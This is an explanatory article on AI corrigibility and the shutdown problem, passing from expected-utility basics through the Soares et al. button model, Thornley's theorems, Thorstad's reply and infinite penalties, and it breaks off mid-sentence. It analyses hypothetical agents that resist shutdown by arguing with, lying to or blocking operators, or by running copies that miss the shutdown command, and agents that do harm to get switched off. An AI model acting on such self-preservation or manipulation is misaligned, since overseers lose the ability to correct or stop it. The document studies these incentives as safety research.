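# Extreme penalties on shutdown and self-destruction in AI corrigibility

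## Expected utility, shutdown buttons and what it means to penalise shutdown

In AI safety research, a corrigible system is one that tolerates or helps its operators' attempts to correct it or switch it off. Researchers want this property because they expect to make mistakes. If a designer gives a capable system the wrong goal, somebody has to be able to stop the system and fix the goal.

A designer can try to make an AI system corrigible by choosing a bad event, such as the system disabling its own off switch, and attaching a penalty so large (perhaps infinite) that no benefit could outweigh it. But a system that plans will also plan around the penalty, and its plans can be worse than the behaviour the designer feared. If shutdown carries the huge penalty, the system may put its own survival above everything else, and if some other event does, the system may shut itself down as the surest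 way to avoid that event. This section explains why, using a little decision theory and a toy model with a shutdown button.

### Expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. An action's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser takes whichever action has the highest expected utility.

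Suppose a delivery robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers today. On the short route, it has an 80% chance of delivering ten parcels and a 20% chance of getting stuck and delivering none. On the long route, it delivers seven for certain. The short route has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the long route has an expected utility of 7, so the robot takes the short route despite the risk.

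Now add 5 to every utility. The short route scores 13, the long route 12, and the robot still takes the short one. Double every utility and the scores are 16 and 14, with the same result. This holds in general, since for any positive number $s$ and any number $c$

$$E[sU + c] = s \cdot E[U] + c,$$

and stretching or shifting every option's score in the same way can't change which comes out on top. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. The representation theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the same freedom built in: if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, a utility function represents them, and it is unique only up to such a transformation. What carries information is the relative size of the gaps. In the ice-cream example of *Utility function*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong,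 the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla, and that ratio survives any shift or stretch.

So a penalty of −1,000 means nothing by itself. It is severe next to outcomes worth 10, and next to outcomes worth −1,000,000 it is a prize. (A utility of −∞ doesn't fit this scheme at all, which causes difficulties of its own.)

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) justified modelling machines as expected-utility maximisers with the usual argument from economics, that an agent that doesn't act like one is open to exploitation. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to find and remove such flaws in itself. This is a prediction about very capable systems, and it doesn't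 follow from the expected-utility theorem, which covers agents that satisfy its axioms but doesn't establish whether any given machine does.

### Utility and reward

Utility is different from reward, though the two are easily confused. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a program gives the system's behaviour a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A utility function describes how the trained agent ranks outcomes, and that ranking may not match the reward used in training.

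The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, distinguishes the reward used in training from the trained agent's utility function. His framework resembles the one used in reinforcement learning, but it has no reward function because he is describing an agent after training. He also notes that the engineers who oversee deep learning have little idea what goes on inside the systems it produces. A designer who subtracts a million points of reward whenever a system tampers with its switch has therefore shaped the system's behaviour during training. It is a separate empirical question whether the trained system ranks outcomes as though tampering lowered their utility by a million. Most of the theory about extreme penalties assumes that the designer can write the utility function directly.

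Even then the designer has to decide what the function refers to. Omohundro imagined a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility is the number in the register, the robot can increase that number without playing chess. He argued that defining utility as the number of games it wins in the world avoids this problem. That is correct but incomplete, because somebody still has to specify "wins in the world" in a form that a machine can use. A penalty on "shutdown" has to be specified with the same care.

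Words like "wants" and "prefers" are shorthand throughout this literature. They mean that the agent acts as if it had the preference.

### Corrigibility, and why agents would lack it

The standard definition of corrigibility comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015). A corrigible agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least to report the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

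Corrigibility is a demanding requirement, and much of the later work addresses only part of it. In Thornley's version, the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps essentially the same three conditions and calls the two kinds of interference BLOCK and CAUSE.

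The shutdown problem doesn't arise for some systems. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did. The problem arises for agents that know they can be shut down and are able to prevent it, because their goals may give them a reason to do so.

Omohundro (2008) opened *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot, which he thought would be dangerous unless its designers took special precautions. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so its utility function gives a low score to any action that lets people switch it off. It will therefore try to prevent shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to fear death.

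Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put this more carefully. If an agent has a final goal (something it pursues for its own sake) that extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios it can make that goal more likely to be achieved by staying around to act on it. This gives it a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. Survival is then an instrumental goal, and because it serves a very wide range of final goals, we can expect agents to pursue it even when we don't know what their final goals are. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug of the kind people feel, whereas people can do things for instrumental reasons, such as filing tax returns, without having a drive to do them.

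He also thought that preserving one's goals was in a sense more basic than preserving oneself. Software can copy itself or move to another machine, so an agent might readily accept losing one running instance if something else carried on with the same goal, but it would resist a change to the goal. As a consequence, Soares and colleagues argue, an agent that maximises $U$ has no reason to help fix the mistake when it learns that its programmers meant it to maximise something else, $U^*$. It still judges the proposed correction by $U$, and by $U$ the correction is a loss.

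This argument applies only if the agent has a goal that reaches into the future, understands that shutdown would interfere with that goal, and can interfere with the shutdown. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) also lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it to honour contracts. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the general thesis with decision theory, supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random. He found biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards preserving desires, which partly supports Bostrom. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that both the informal and the formal versions of the argument need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support claims about existential risk.

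An agent that values survival only as a means to its goals will give up only a limited amount to survive. A chess robot that expects to play few more games loses little by being shut down, so it will not sacrifice much to avoid it. An extreme penalty on shutdown removes that limit, because the designer has made survival valuable in itself and ranked it above everything else the agent could achieve.

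### A model with a button

Soares and colleagues built a three-step setting simple enough for proofs. First the agent takes an action $a_1$. Then the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent receives an observation $o$ of which they did. Finally the agent takes a second action $a_2$, and some of the actions available at this step count as shutting down.

The agent works backwards. For each first action and each observation it finds the second action with the highest utility, $A_2(a_1, o)$. It then picks the first action that maximises

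$$\sum_{o} p(o\,;a_1)\; U\big(a_1, o, A_2(a_1,o)\big),$$

where $p(o\,;a_1)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after taking $a_1$. Everything interesting follows from the fact that this probability depends on $a_1$. The agent acts before the programmers decide about the button, and what it does can change their decision. It might deceive them, or stand in front of the button, or alarm them so badly that they press it.

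Two utility functions go into the model. The normal utility $U_N$ is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want done, and they don't fully trust it. The shutdown utility $U_S$ rewards shutting down. In the simplest case it pays a constant $c_{high}$, the shutdown value, if the agent shuts down after a press, and a lower constant $c_{low}$ if it carries on regardless. The task is to combine the two into a single function $U$ that meets five conditions, or desiderata:

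1. $U$ gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. $U$ gives it no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. $U$ gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring about a press.
4. $U$ gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

The obvious combination uses $U_N$ when nobody presses the button and $U_S$ when somebody does. Adding a constant to only one of these functions can then change the agent's preferences.

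Suppose there is a 50% chance that the delivery robot's operator presses the button. If the robot simply gets on with its work, it can expect 8 parcels' worth of utility when no press comes. It can instead argue with the operator first, which cuts the chance of a press to 10% but leaves time for one parcel fewer, so its utility without a press is 7. If the operator presses the button, $U_S$ gives 8 for shutting down and 7 for ignoring the button. Getting on with the work therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, while arguing has 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.1, so the robot leaves the operator alone.

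Subtracting 8 from both values in $U_S$ means that it assigns 0 to shutting down and −1 to ignoring the button. $U_S$ still expresses the same preference, so the robot still shuts down after a press. But the shift makes a press worse relative to no press. Getting on with the work now scores 4 and arguing scores 6.3, so the robot argues. A large enough upward shift makes the robot try to cause a press instead, and Soares and colleagues prove a threshold theorem for each direction.

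The same incentive arises outside shutdown, and *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates it with a casino game. A gambler with an even chance of winning $100 or $10 can expect $55. She should accept a cut in the top prize to $90 if that raises her chance of winning it to three in four, because she can then expect $70. But if both outcomes pay $100, paying to change the odds only loses her money. An expected-value maximiser will give up some value to influence an event whenever the event affects its payoff, and the pressing of the shutdown button is one such event.

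The model is heavily simplified. *Corrigibility* (2015) says that nobody is expected to attach a literal button of this kind to a real machine, and that assuming a ready-made $U_S$ is unrealistic. If an agent is told to shut down halfway through constructing a building, for example, it is unclear whether it should stop all its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or take down what it has built, which could keep it running for days. The paper also reports no known $U$ that meets all five desiderata.

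### Four events a designer might penalise

"Penalising shutdown" can mean several things, and the results that follow depend on which event carries the penalty.

The simplest case is a penalty on shutdown by the operators, which in the model means a very low $c_{high}$. A designer might choose this as a deterrent, hoping that the agent will behave well so that nobody presses the button. But the agent can avoid the penalty just as effectively by keeping people away from the button, and it has the same incentive to do so when the operators have good reason to press it.

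A designer might instead penalise self-destruction, perhaps to stop an expensive robot from driving off a ledge. But in the three-step model, shutting down is also an action that the agent itself takes. Unless the designer distinguishes between an agent ending its own operation on command and doing so unprompted, the penalty also applies when the agent obeys the shutdown button.

The third candidate, disabling or disobeying the off switch, seems the most promising, since it targets exactly the behaviour that operators fear. Disabling happens at the first action. Disobeying happens at the second and corresponds to a very low $c_{low}$, with $c_{high}$ unchanged. *Human Control* (2023) also distinguishes between the agent's decision to obey and the system actually having shut down, where "the system" includes any subagents. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that has set copies of itself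 running on other machines. The original shuts down, but the copies never receive the message. A penalty on the decision would not apply to that agent, whereas a penalty on the outcome would. But every press carries some risk of a botched shutdown, so penalising the outcome gives the agent a reason to prefer that nobody presses the button.

Soares and colleagues also had a broader objection to penalties of this kind. If an agent already has a reason to mislead its programmers, penalising "deception" gives it a reason to search for ways of misleading them that the definition doesn't cover. They thought it unwise to run such a search even if one expects it to fail, and compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Their argument is about incentives and isn't backed by an experiment. It applies only when the agent already has a reason to deceive,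 which is the case in the shutdown problem for almost any $U_N$.

Finally, a designer might penalise catastrophe without mentioning the switch. This could make the agent either more or less willing to shut down. An agent that believes it is the most likely cause of a catastrophe has a reason to shut down, while one that believes it is the best defence against a catastrophe has a reason to keep running, whatever its operators say. The effect also depends on the wording, because a penalty on *causing* a catastrophe doesn't reward the agent for preventing one that someone else would cause.

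Two descriptive labels are useful for the extremes, though they are not established technical terms and Soares and colleagues do not use them. "Survival fetishism" describes an agent that values its continued operation above everything else, including its task, and so violates the second desideratum. "Suicidal corrigibility" describes an agent that is easy to switch off because it would rather be off, and so violates the third. Moving the same penalty from shutdown to catastrophe can be enough to turn the first kind of agent into the second.

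## How the value placed on shutdown makes an agent resist it or seek it

Lowering the delivery robot's shutdown value by 8 was enough to make it argue with its operator. Soares and colleagues proved that every agent of this kind has such a threshold if a suitable manipulative action is available, and their proof gives its exact value. The same algebra shows how much an agent will sacrifice to escape a penalty of a given size.

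### The two thresholds

Call the agent's ordinary first action $a^*$. Suppose it also has an alternative, $a^-$, that makes a press less likely but does the task a little worse. It might lie to the programmers, for example, or lock the door of the room with the button. Comparing the two actions takes four quantities:

- $v_N(a)$ is the value of a first action $a$ according to the normal utility $U_N$, supposing that nobody presses the button and that the agent then takes its best second action.
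- $p(Pr\,;a)$ is the probability of a press after $a$, and $p(\neg Pr\,;a)$ is the probability of no press.
- $\chi = v_N(a^*) - v_N(a^-)$ is what the manipulation costs in task value.
- $\delta = p(\neg Pr\,;a^-) - p(\neg Pr\,;a^*)$ is the extra chance of no press that the manipulation buys.

Both $\chi$ and $\delta$ are positive. After a press the agent shuts down and receives the shutdown value $c_{high}$, because ignoring the button would bring it only $c_{low}$. The two actions therefore have these expected utilities:

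$$E[U\,;a^*] = p(\neg Pr\,;a^*)\,v_N(a^*) + p(Pr\,;a^*)\,c_{high}$$

$$E[U\,;a^-] = p(\neg Pr\,;a^-)\,v_N(a^-) + p(Pr\,;a^-)\,c_{high}$$

Subtracting the upper line from the lower one gives

$$E[U\,;a^-] - E[U\,;a^*] = \delta\,\big(v_N(a^-) - c_{high}\big) - p(\neg Pr\,;a^*)\,\chi.$$

The manipulation gains the agent an extra chance $\delta$ of ending up with $v_N(a^-)$ rather than $c_{high}$. Against that, the agent loses $\chi$ in the cases where nobody would have pressed the button anyway. The gain exceeds the loss whenever $c_{high}$ is below

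$$\zeta = v_N(a^-) - \frac{p(\neg Pr\,;a^*)\,\chi}{\delta}.$$

Theorem 1 shows that for any manipulation $a^-$ that lowers the chance of a press, however much the agent gives up to take it, there is a shutdown value low enough to make it worthwhile.

Theorem 2 covers an action $a^+$ that also costs $\chi$ in task value but makes a press more likely. Soares and colleagues leave its proof to symmetry, and it takes one line. If $\delta$ now stands for the extra chance of a press, the agent prefers $a^+$ to $a^*$ whenever

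$$c_{high} > v_N(a^+) + \frac{p(\neg Pr\,;a^*)\,\chi}{\delta}.$$

Suppose that the delivery robot's normal round is worth 10 if the robot isn't shut down, and that the chance of a press is 0.5. The robot can argue with the operator first, which lowers the value of the round to 9 and the chance of a press to 0.1. Or it can park across a fire exit, which also lowers the value to 9 but raises the chance of a press to 0.9. If shutdown is worth $c$, the normal round scores $5 + 0.5c$, arguing scores $8.1 + 0.1c$ and blocking the exit scores $0.9 + 0.9c$. Arguing beats the normal round if $c$ is below 7.75, and blocking the exit beats it if $c$ is above 10.25. Between those values, the robot does its normal round and doesn't try to change the chance of a press.

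An interval of 2.5 around a task worth 10 may look like a comfortable margin. But its width depends on the cost of manipulation, and it closes on 10 as that cost falls:

| Cost of manipulation ($\chi$) | Robot prevents a press below | Robot causes a press above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.75 | 10.25 |
| 0.5 | 8.875 | 10.125 |
| 0.1 | 9.775 | 10.025 |
| 0.01 | 9.9775 | 10.0025 |

So the designer's margin for error shrinks as the agent gets better at manipulating people, which is when the designer most needs it. The only shutdown value that is safe however good the robot is at manipulating people is 10, the most task value it can get if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues give this as the general rule for their simple model. A designer who uses a fixed number has to know that maximum beforehand and hope it never changes, so the best-known repair replaces the number with a compensating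 term that changes with the value the agent expects to get.

The interval also extends much further below 10 than above it. Manipulation reduces task value, which counts only if nobody presses the button. A robot that argues will probably stay on, so it loses some task value nine times out of ten, while one that blocks the fire exit will probably be off and has that loss only one time in ten.

### What a penalty of −1,000 does

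Suppose the shutdown value is instead −1,000, and $c_{low}$ is −1,001 so that the robot still obeys a press. The normal round has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495. A manipulation that cuts the chance of a press to 0.1 and leaves a task value of $v$ has an expected utility of $0.9v - 100$, which is better than −495 if $v$ is above about −439. The task is worth 10 in a normal round, so the robot will sacrifice up to about 449 units of task value to make a press less likely.

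A round is worth only 10 units, so the robot can't lose 449 units by delivering fewer parcels. It has to do something that $U_N$ scores as a disaster, such as wrecking the depot. Even if the programmers wrote a penalty for this into $U_N$, the robot will take the penalty into account and wreck the depot anyway. Soares and colleagues make the same point more generally, saying that with a low enough shutdown value, the agent could have an incentive to resist even if $U_N$ penalised resistance.

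In this example, the maximum sacrifice is always four ninths of the gap between 10 and the shutdown value, so it keeps growing as the penalty grows. With a penalty of a million, it is about 444,000. The robot would also sacrifice a lot for a small reduction in risk. With the shutdown value at −1,000, it would give up almost 20 units, twice the value of its entire round, to lower the chance of a press from 50% to 49%.

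The robot can keep people from pressing the button by behaving well. Soares and colleagues note that an action can satisfy their two inequalities without being manipulative. For instance, an agent might reassure its programmers by taking extra care to ensure that a new subagent obeys shutdown commands. But the robot's calculation includes only the task value and the probability of a press, so the robot is indifferent between lying and doing good work if both have the same effect on those two quantities.

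The other constant, $c_{low}$, doesn't affect these sums because the robot always shuts down after a press, but it matters if shutdown sometimes fails. Nalisnick's lecture slides, *The Off-Switch Problem*, include a probability of shutting down after the command and note that an agent will avoid the command if $c_{low}$ is too far below $c_{high}$. Suppose a designer sets the shutdown value at the safe 10 and attaches the −1,000 to disobeying the button. If shutdown fails once in a hundred presses, a press is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −0.1 to the robot. This is below 7.75, so the robot argues with the operator. A failure rate of about 0.22% would be enough to make it do so.

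### Doing harm in order to be switched off

If the value placed on shutdown is very high, the robot tries to get itself shut down. If it can reach the button, it presses it, and the operator has a useless robot. If the button has been put out of reach as a precaution, the robot needs a person to press it. People press shutdown buttons when a machine does something bad, so the robot has a reason to do harm. Soares and colleagues concluded that such an agent might deliberately do so to convince its programmers to press the button.

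Suppose the shutdown value is 1,000. The normal round scores 505, and a harmful action that raises the chance of a press to 0.9 beats this even if it lowers the task value to nearly −3,950. The robot will give up almost 3,960 units to be switched off, about nine times what it would give up to stay on when the shutdown value was −1,000. The reason is again that task value counts only if nobody presses. In the simplest version of $U_S$, shutting down after a press scores 1,000 whatever the robot did beforehand, so the harm counts only in the one case in ten where the provocation fails. If an act were shocking enough to make a press certain, the harm would not count at all.

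A designer could make $U_S$ count the damage as well. This would deter the most damaging actions, but a robot that could make a press certain would still do so if the damage were less than 495, because 1,000 minus the damage would still exceed 505. The operators can't solve the problem by resolving never to press the button either, because they would then have no off switch.

Some researchers want agents to seek shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes shutdown as an AI system's only final goal and argues that the manipulation problem is not so serious. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores a similar design and warns that an agent might shut itself down by blowing up the world.

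### Agents that don't maximise expected utility

Both thresholds assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Thornley proved three theorems that give reason to doubt that an agent with less orderly preferences would escape the thresholds. The theorems concern preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible futures with the probabilities the agent assigns to them.

His First Theorem is about what he calls a shutdown-influencing state. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else, so manipulation is free. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

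- Option Set Independence: how it ranks two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Backward Induction: it predicts what it would do at the next step in each possible situation, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: it doesn't care about manipulation as such, so two futures that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button are equally good to it.
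- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between prospects that it ranks as equal makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Better Chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance.

If such an agent prefers its prospects when the shutdown button stays unpressed to its prospects when the button is pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause the press. The main step of the proof uses Better Chances. The agent sees its three actions as giving different probabilities to the same two prospects, and it chooses the action that makes its preferred prospect most likely.

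Soares and colleagues showed that one action has a higher expected utility than another, which gives the agent an incentive. Thornley showed when the agent will act on that incentive. His theorem also covers more agents, because it doesn't require utilities or even an agent that can compare every pair of prospects. But it leaves out anything the agent loses by manipulating, which corresponds to setting $\chi$ to zero in the worked example and shrinks the safe interval to a point. When the agent loses nothing by resisting, the slightest preference against shutdown is enough to make it resist, so even a small penalty can cause resistance. The size of the penalty matters once the agent loses something by resisting.

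The Second Theorem limits how far a designer can give an agent no preference about the button. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries, so whenever it has no preference between them, it is indifferent. Under these assumptions, if the agent has no preference between X and Y, it must prefer anything better than X to Y, and prefer Y to anything worse than X. Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. It may have a short run or a long one, find between zero and five facts in either, and prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four, it must prefer that short run to a long run with three. It can be indifferent in at most six of the 36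 pairs, so it has a preference between the short run and the long one in at least 30. The robot's shutdown value has the same limitation, since a single number can match only one level of task value. Thornley argues that an agent must tell good results from bad ones to be useful, and that this leaves it with many preferences about shutdown too.

The Third Theorem keeps the three assumptions of the Second and adds Pareto Indifference, the assumption that two futures are equally good to the agent if they match at every step in how far it achieves its goal and in when the press comes. The theorem applies to a patient agent, meaning one that is willing to achieve less of its goal now in return for achieving more later. Whenever the agent is willing to make that trade, it is also willing to achieve less now either to prevent a later press or to cause one.

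Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and that an idle step before shutdown makes no difference to it. Then it would rather find nothing at the first step, find 101 facts at the second and then be shut down than find 50 facts at the first step and be shut down at the second, so it will give up all 50 if it must do so to stay on for the 101. A more patient agent would give up more. Training could make an agent impatient by giving less reward for later results, but Thornley points out that this also makes it less useful, and the designer would need to ensure that manipulation always required the agent to give up more than it was willing to.

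These are statements about which futures an agent prefers, and Thornley says only that they "suggest" it will spend resources on the button. Like other agents that value survival only as a means, the fact-finder will sacrifice only so much. It gives up 50 facts to gain 101, but it would not give up 200 for the same gain.

Thornley doubts that trainers could reliably make an agent dislike manipulating the button, which would break Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, the assumption that looks easiest to break. He gives two reasons. First, the aversion may not cover the right actions. If trainers give the agent less reward whenever it blocks a person's way to the button, until it stops, it may learn to dislike manipulation in general, or it may learn to dislike only that way of blocking and still build a decoy button or get another agent to stand in the way. Nobody understands current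 systems well enough to tell which it has learned. Second, the aversion may be too weak, holding throughout training but giving way when the agent meets a much larger opportunity than any it met there. An extreme penalty, if trainers could instil it, would make the aversion stronger but would not correct which actions it covers.

### Preferences that change when somebody asks

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad thinks the First Theorem describes the wrong situation. He gives the example of his dog picking up something foul on a walk. The dog has an unconditional preference to eat it, but conditional on being told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it, and does. Thornley's agent decides what to do about its shutdown button when nobody has asked it to shut down, so its choice reveals only its unconditional preferences.

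Thorstad therefore adds a step to the model in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. He argues that the request could change the agent's behaviour in two ways, with different implications for the theorem.

If people ask the agent to shut down, their request is evidence that carrying on may be much worse than it thought, and an agent that takes this seriously may come to prefer shutdown. This reply is consistent with all six of Thornley's assumptions, including Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. The theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will seek shutdown, because the agent's beliefs have changed which outcome it prefers. Thorstad models this reply on *The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), who studied a robot that is uncertain about its own objective. They found that a robot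 that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable its off switch, unless the human is perfectly rational, and concluded that an appropriate level of uncertainty makes designs safer.

How far this helps depends on how uncertain the agent remains. Nalisnick considers an agent that is sure its plan is worth some positive amount $u$. If the human will approve the plan with probability $\pi$, waiting for approval is worth $\pi u$ and going ahead is worth $u$, so waiting is never better. Soares and colleagues also worried that an agent might resolve its uncertainty in the wrong way. Their example is an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. They expected it to study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

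An extreme penalty on shutdown means that the evidence from a shutdown request hardly affects whether the agent resists. Suppose a request convinces the delivery robot that its round will injure someone, and its estimate of the round's value falls from 10 to −50. If the robot values shutdown at 10, it would now prefer to be shut down. If it values shutdown at −1,000, with the other numbers unchanged, it would still argue with its operator unless it believed the round was worth less than −997.75.

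Thorstad's other reply denies one of Thornley's assumptions, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. When somebody asks an agent to shut down, an agent that cares about respecting human preferences won't be indifferent between complying and interfering with the button, even if the two futures are otherwise identical. It might be indifferent when nobody has asked. The theorem's proof is still valid, but the theorem then doesn't apply in the cases that matter most.

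This is the same assumption that Thornley considered breaking by training, and his doubts apply here too, since somebody still has to produce an agent whose respect for requests is general and strong enough. Thorstad answers that designers would need to train this particular aversion deliberately only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and to ignore people who begged it to stop. Claiming that an agent has those dispositions goes much further than claiming that it won't always do what people want. Thorstad illustrates the difference with his dog, which often disobeys him but won't eat him.

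The answer is reasonable for Thorstad's problem, which is narrower than Thornley's. Thorstad is concerned with shutdown requests when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and he doesn't require the agent to refrain from causing its own shutdown. Most requests would be less dramatic. If an operator wants to switch a robot off for a software update, the request gives the robot little reason to think that carrying on would be harmful, so only its respect for the request would keep it from interfering.

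The order of events also matters. In Thorstad's model, the request arrives before the agent chooses what to do about the button. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent moves first. The robot with the −1,000 penalty shuts down whenever somebody presses the button, so it already prefers to shut down conditional on a press, but it does its damage beforehand to prevent the press. Thorstad's own conditions forbid an agent to prevent shutdown requests, but a preference that takes effect only when a request arrives can't ensure this. The agent would also need a preference against preventing requests that nobody has made yet.

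## What a utility of minus infinity does to an agent's choices

With a shutdown value of −1,000, the delivery robot would give up as much as 449 units of task value to make a press less likely. A designer who wants an absolute rule may find any such limit too weak. A utility of −∞ seems to remove the limit, because no finite gain can make up for it.

The effect of assigning an event a utility of minus infinity depends on how the agent calculates with infinity. If it follows the usual arithmetic for infinite quantities, it has no basis for choosing between its options. If it instead treats −∞ as meaning that avoiding the event comes before everything else, it can choose, but it will ruin its whole task for a negligible reduction in risk.

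### Why every action ties

In the usual arithmetic, −∞ plus any finite number is −∞, and so is −∞ times any positive number. Suppose an action leads to the penalised event with probability $p$ and otherwise earns a task value of $v$. Its expected utility is

$$p \times (-\infty) + (1-p)\,v = -\infty$$

for every $p$ above zero. Neither the risk nor the task value makes any difference. If the robot drives carefully and runs a one-in-a-billion risk of the event, it scores −∞. If it drives into the river, it also scores −∞.

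An action that made the event impossible would avoid an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent would prefer it to every risky action, however bad its other effects were. But a sensible agent gives hardly anything a probability of exactly zero. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek, 2003) discusses regularity, a condition many philosophers accept, which permits a probability of zero only for contradictions. The reason is that an agent that is certain of anything else would stay certain whatever evidence it saw. The robot can't rule out a power cut or a lightning strike on any route, so if it satisfies regularity, all its actions tie at minus infinity.

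When actions tie, the robot has no basis for choosing between them, but it may still act. Many programs that search a list for the largest value return the first one they find, so the robot might do whatever its programmer listed first. One action may also seem perfectly safe if the software rounds very small probabilities down to zero and treats zero times infinity as zero. The robot will then take that action even if it wrecks the depot.

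Adding an infinite reward makes the problem worse. Suppose the robot gets +∞ for saving a human life and −∞ for being shut down. Every action has some chance of leading to each, so its expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The robot then can't compare its actions at all, not even to call them tied, as it could when they all scored −∞.

Leaving the agent uncertain about its objective doesn't remove the problem caused by an infinite term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the general argument that a small probability of infinite utilities, multiplied by infinity, is still infinite. If the agent gives a 1% chance to a candidate objective that contains −∞, every action scores −∞ again.

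### Pascal's wager

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem with a utility of positive infinity instead. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a person should wager on God's existence by living in a way that fosters belief. If God exists, the reward is infinite, and everything else at stake is finite. So if the probability that God exists is above zero, wagering for God has infinite expected utility, which exceeds the finite expected utility of wagering against.

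Hájek, developing points by Jeffrey and Duff, argued that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if his premises are true. Suppose somebody tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as wagering outright. A plan that leaves the choice of action to chance is called a mixed strategy. Mixed strategies with much worse odds do equally well, such as wagering only if a lottery ticket wins. Even a person who ignores the question and goes for a beer has some chance of ending up a believer. Everything that person might do has the same infinite expected utility, so practical reasoning becomes useless.

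If a robot assigns a utility of −∞ to an event, any action that leaves some chance of the event has an expected utility of −∞. When precautions can't remove that chance entirely, taking all of them has the same expected utility as tossing a coin to decide whether to take them.

In *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, Monton (2011) replied that a person who tosses the coin and gets tails is back where they started. If the first toss was rational, so is the next, and they should keep tossing until they get heads. Since they can foresee that they will end up wagering for God, they may as well do so at once. Robertson objected that a person could face a sequence of gambles and never win. For example, someone who rolls a four-sided die, then a nine-sided die, then a sixteen-sided die and so on has only a one-half chance of ever rolling a one. Easwaran and Monton answered by imagining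 uncountably many rolls in a short time, which they admitted was physically impossible.

Whoever is right about the dice, the reply doesn't help the robot, because of a limit that Monton himself pointed out. His argument works for people who can choose whether to believe. If someone might come to believe without trying, not trying also has infinite expected utility, so his argument gives them no reason to try. The robot is in a similar position, because the event might happen whatever it does.

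Other replies change how the agent compares infinite prospects. Jackson and Rogers pointed out that it can be rational to prefer one infinite good to another. In one of Hájek's examples, a person could drink either superb cognac or mediocre coffee for ever. Both would give infinite total pleasure, but the person can still prefer the cognac. Schlesinger proposed that when expected utilities are infinite, people should choose the action most likely to win the prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager*, Sorensen objected that this rule is ad hoc, because it lacks the kind of foundation that supports maximising expected utility. Bartha tried to supply such a foundation in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, which uses ratios between utilities and allows the ratios to be infinite.

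One of Hájek's own repairs uses the surreal numbers, a number system in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. Another gives each outcome two scores, one "heavenly" and one "earthly", and lets any gain in the expected heavenly score outweigh any loss in the earthly one. Hájek compared this to looking up two-letter words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first.

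Under any of these repairs, the agent prefers whichever action makes the penalized event less likely, and considers the task only when the probabilities are equal. (With surreal numbers, the task can also decide the choice when the probabilities differ by an infinitely small amount.) The repairs therefore end the paralysis by giving avoidance of the event lexicographic priority over the task.

### When a billionth decides

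Suppose the robot has to choose between two actions:

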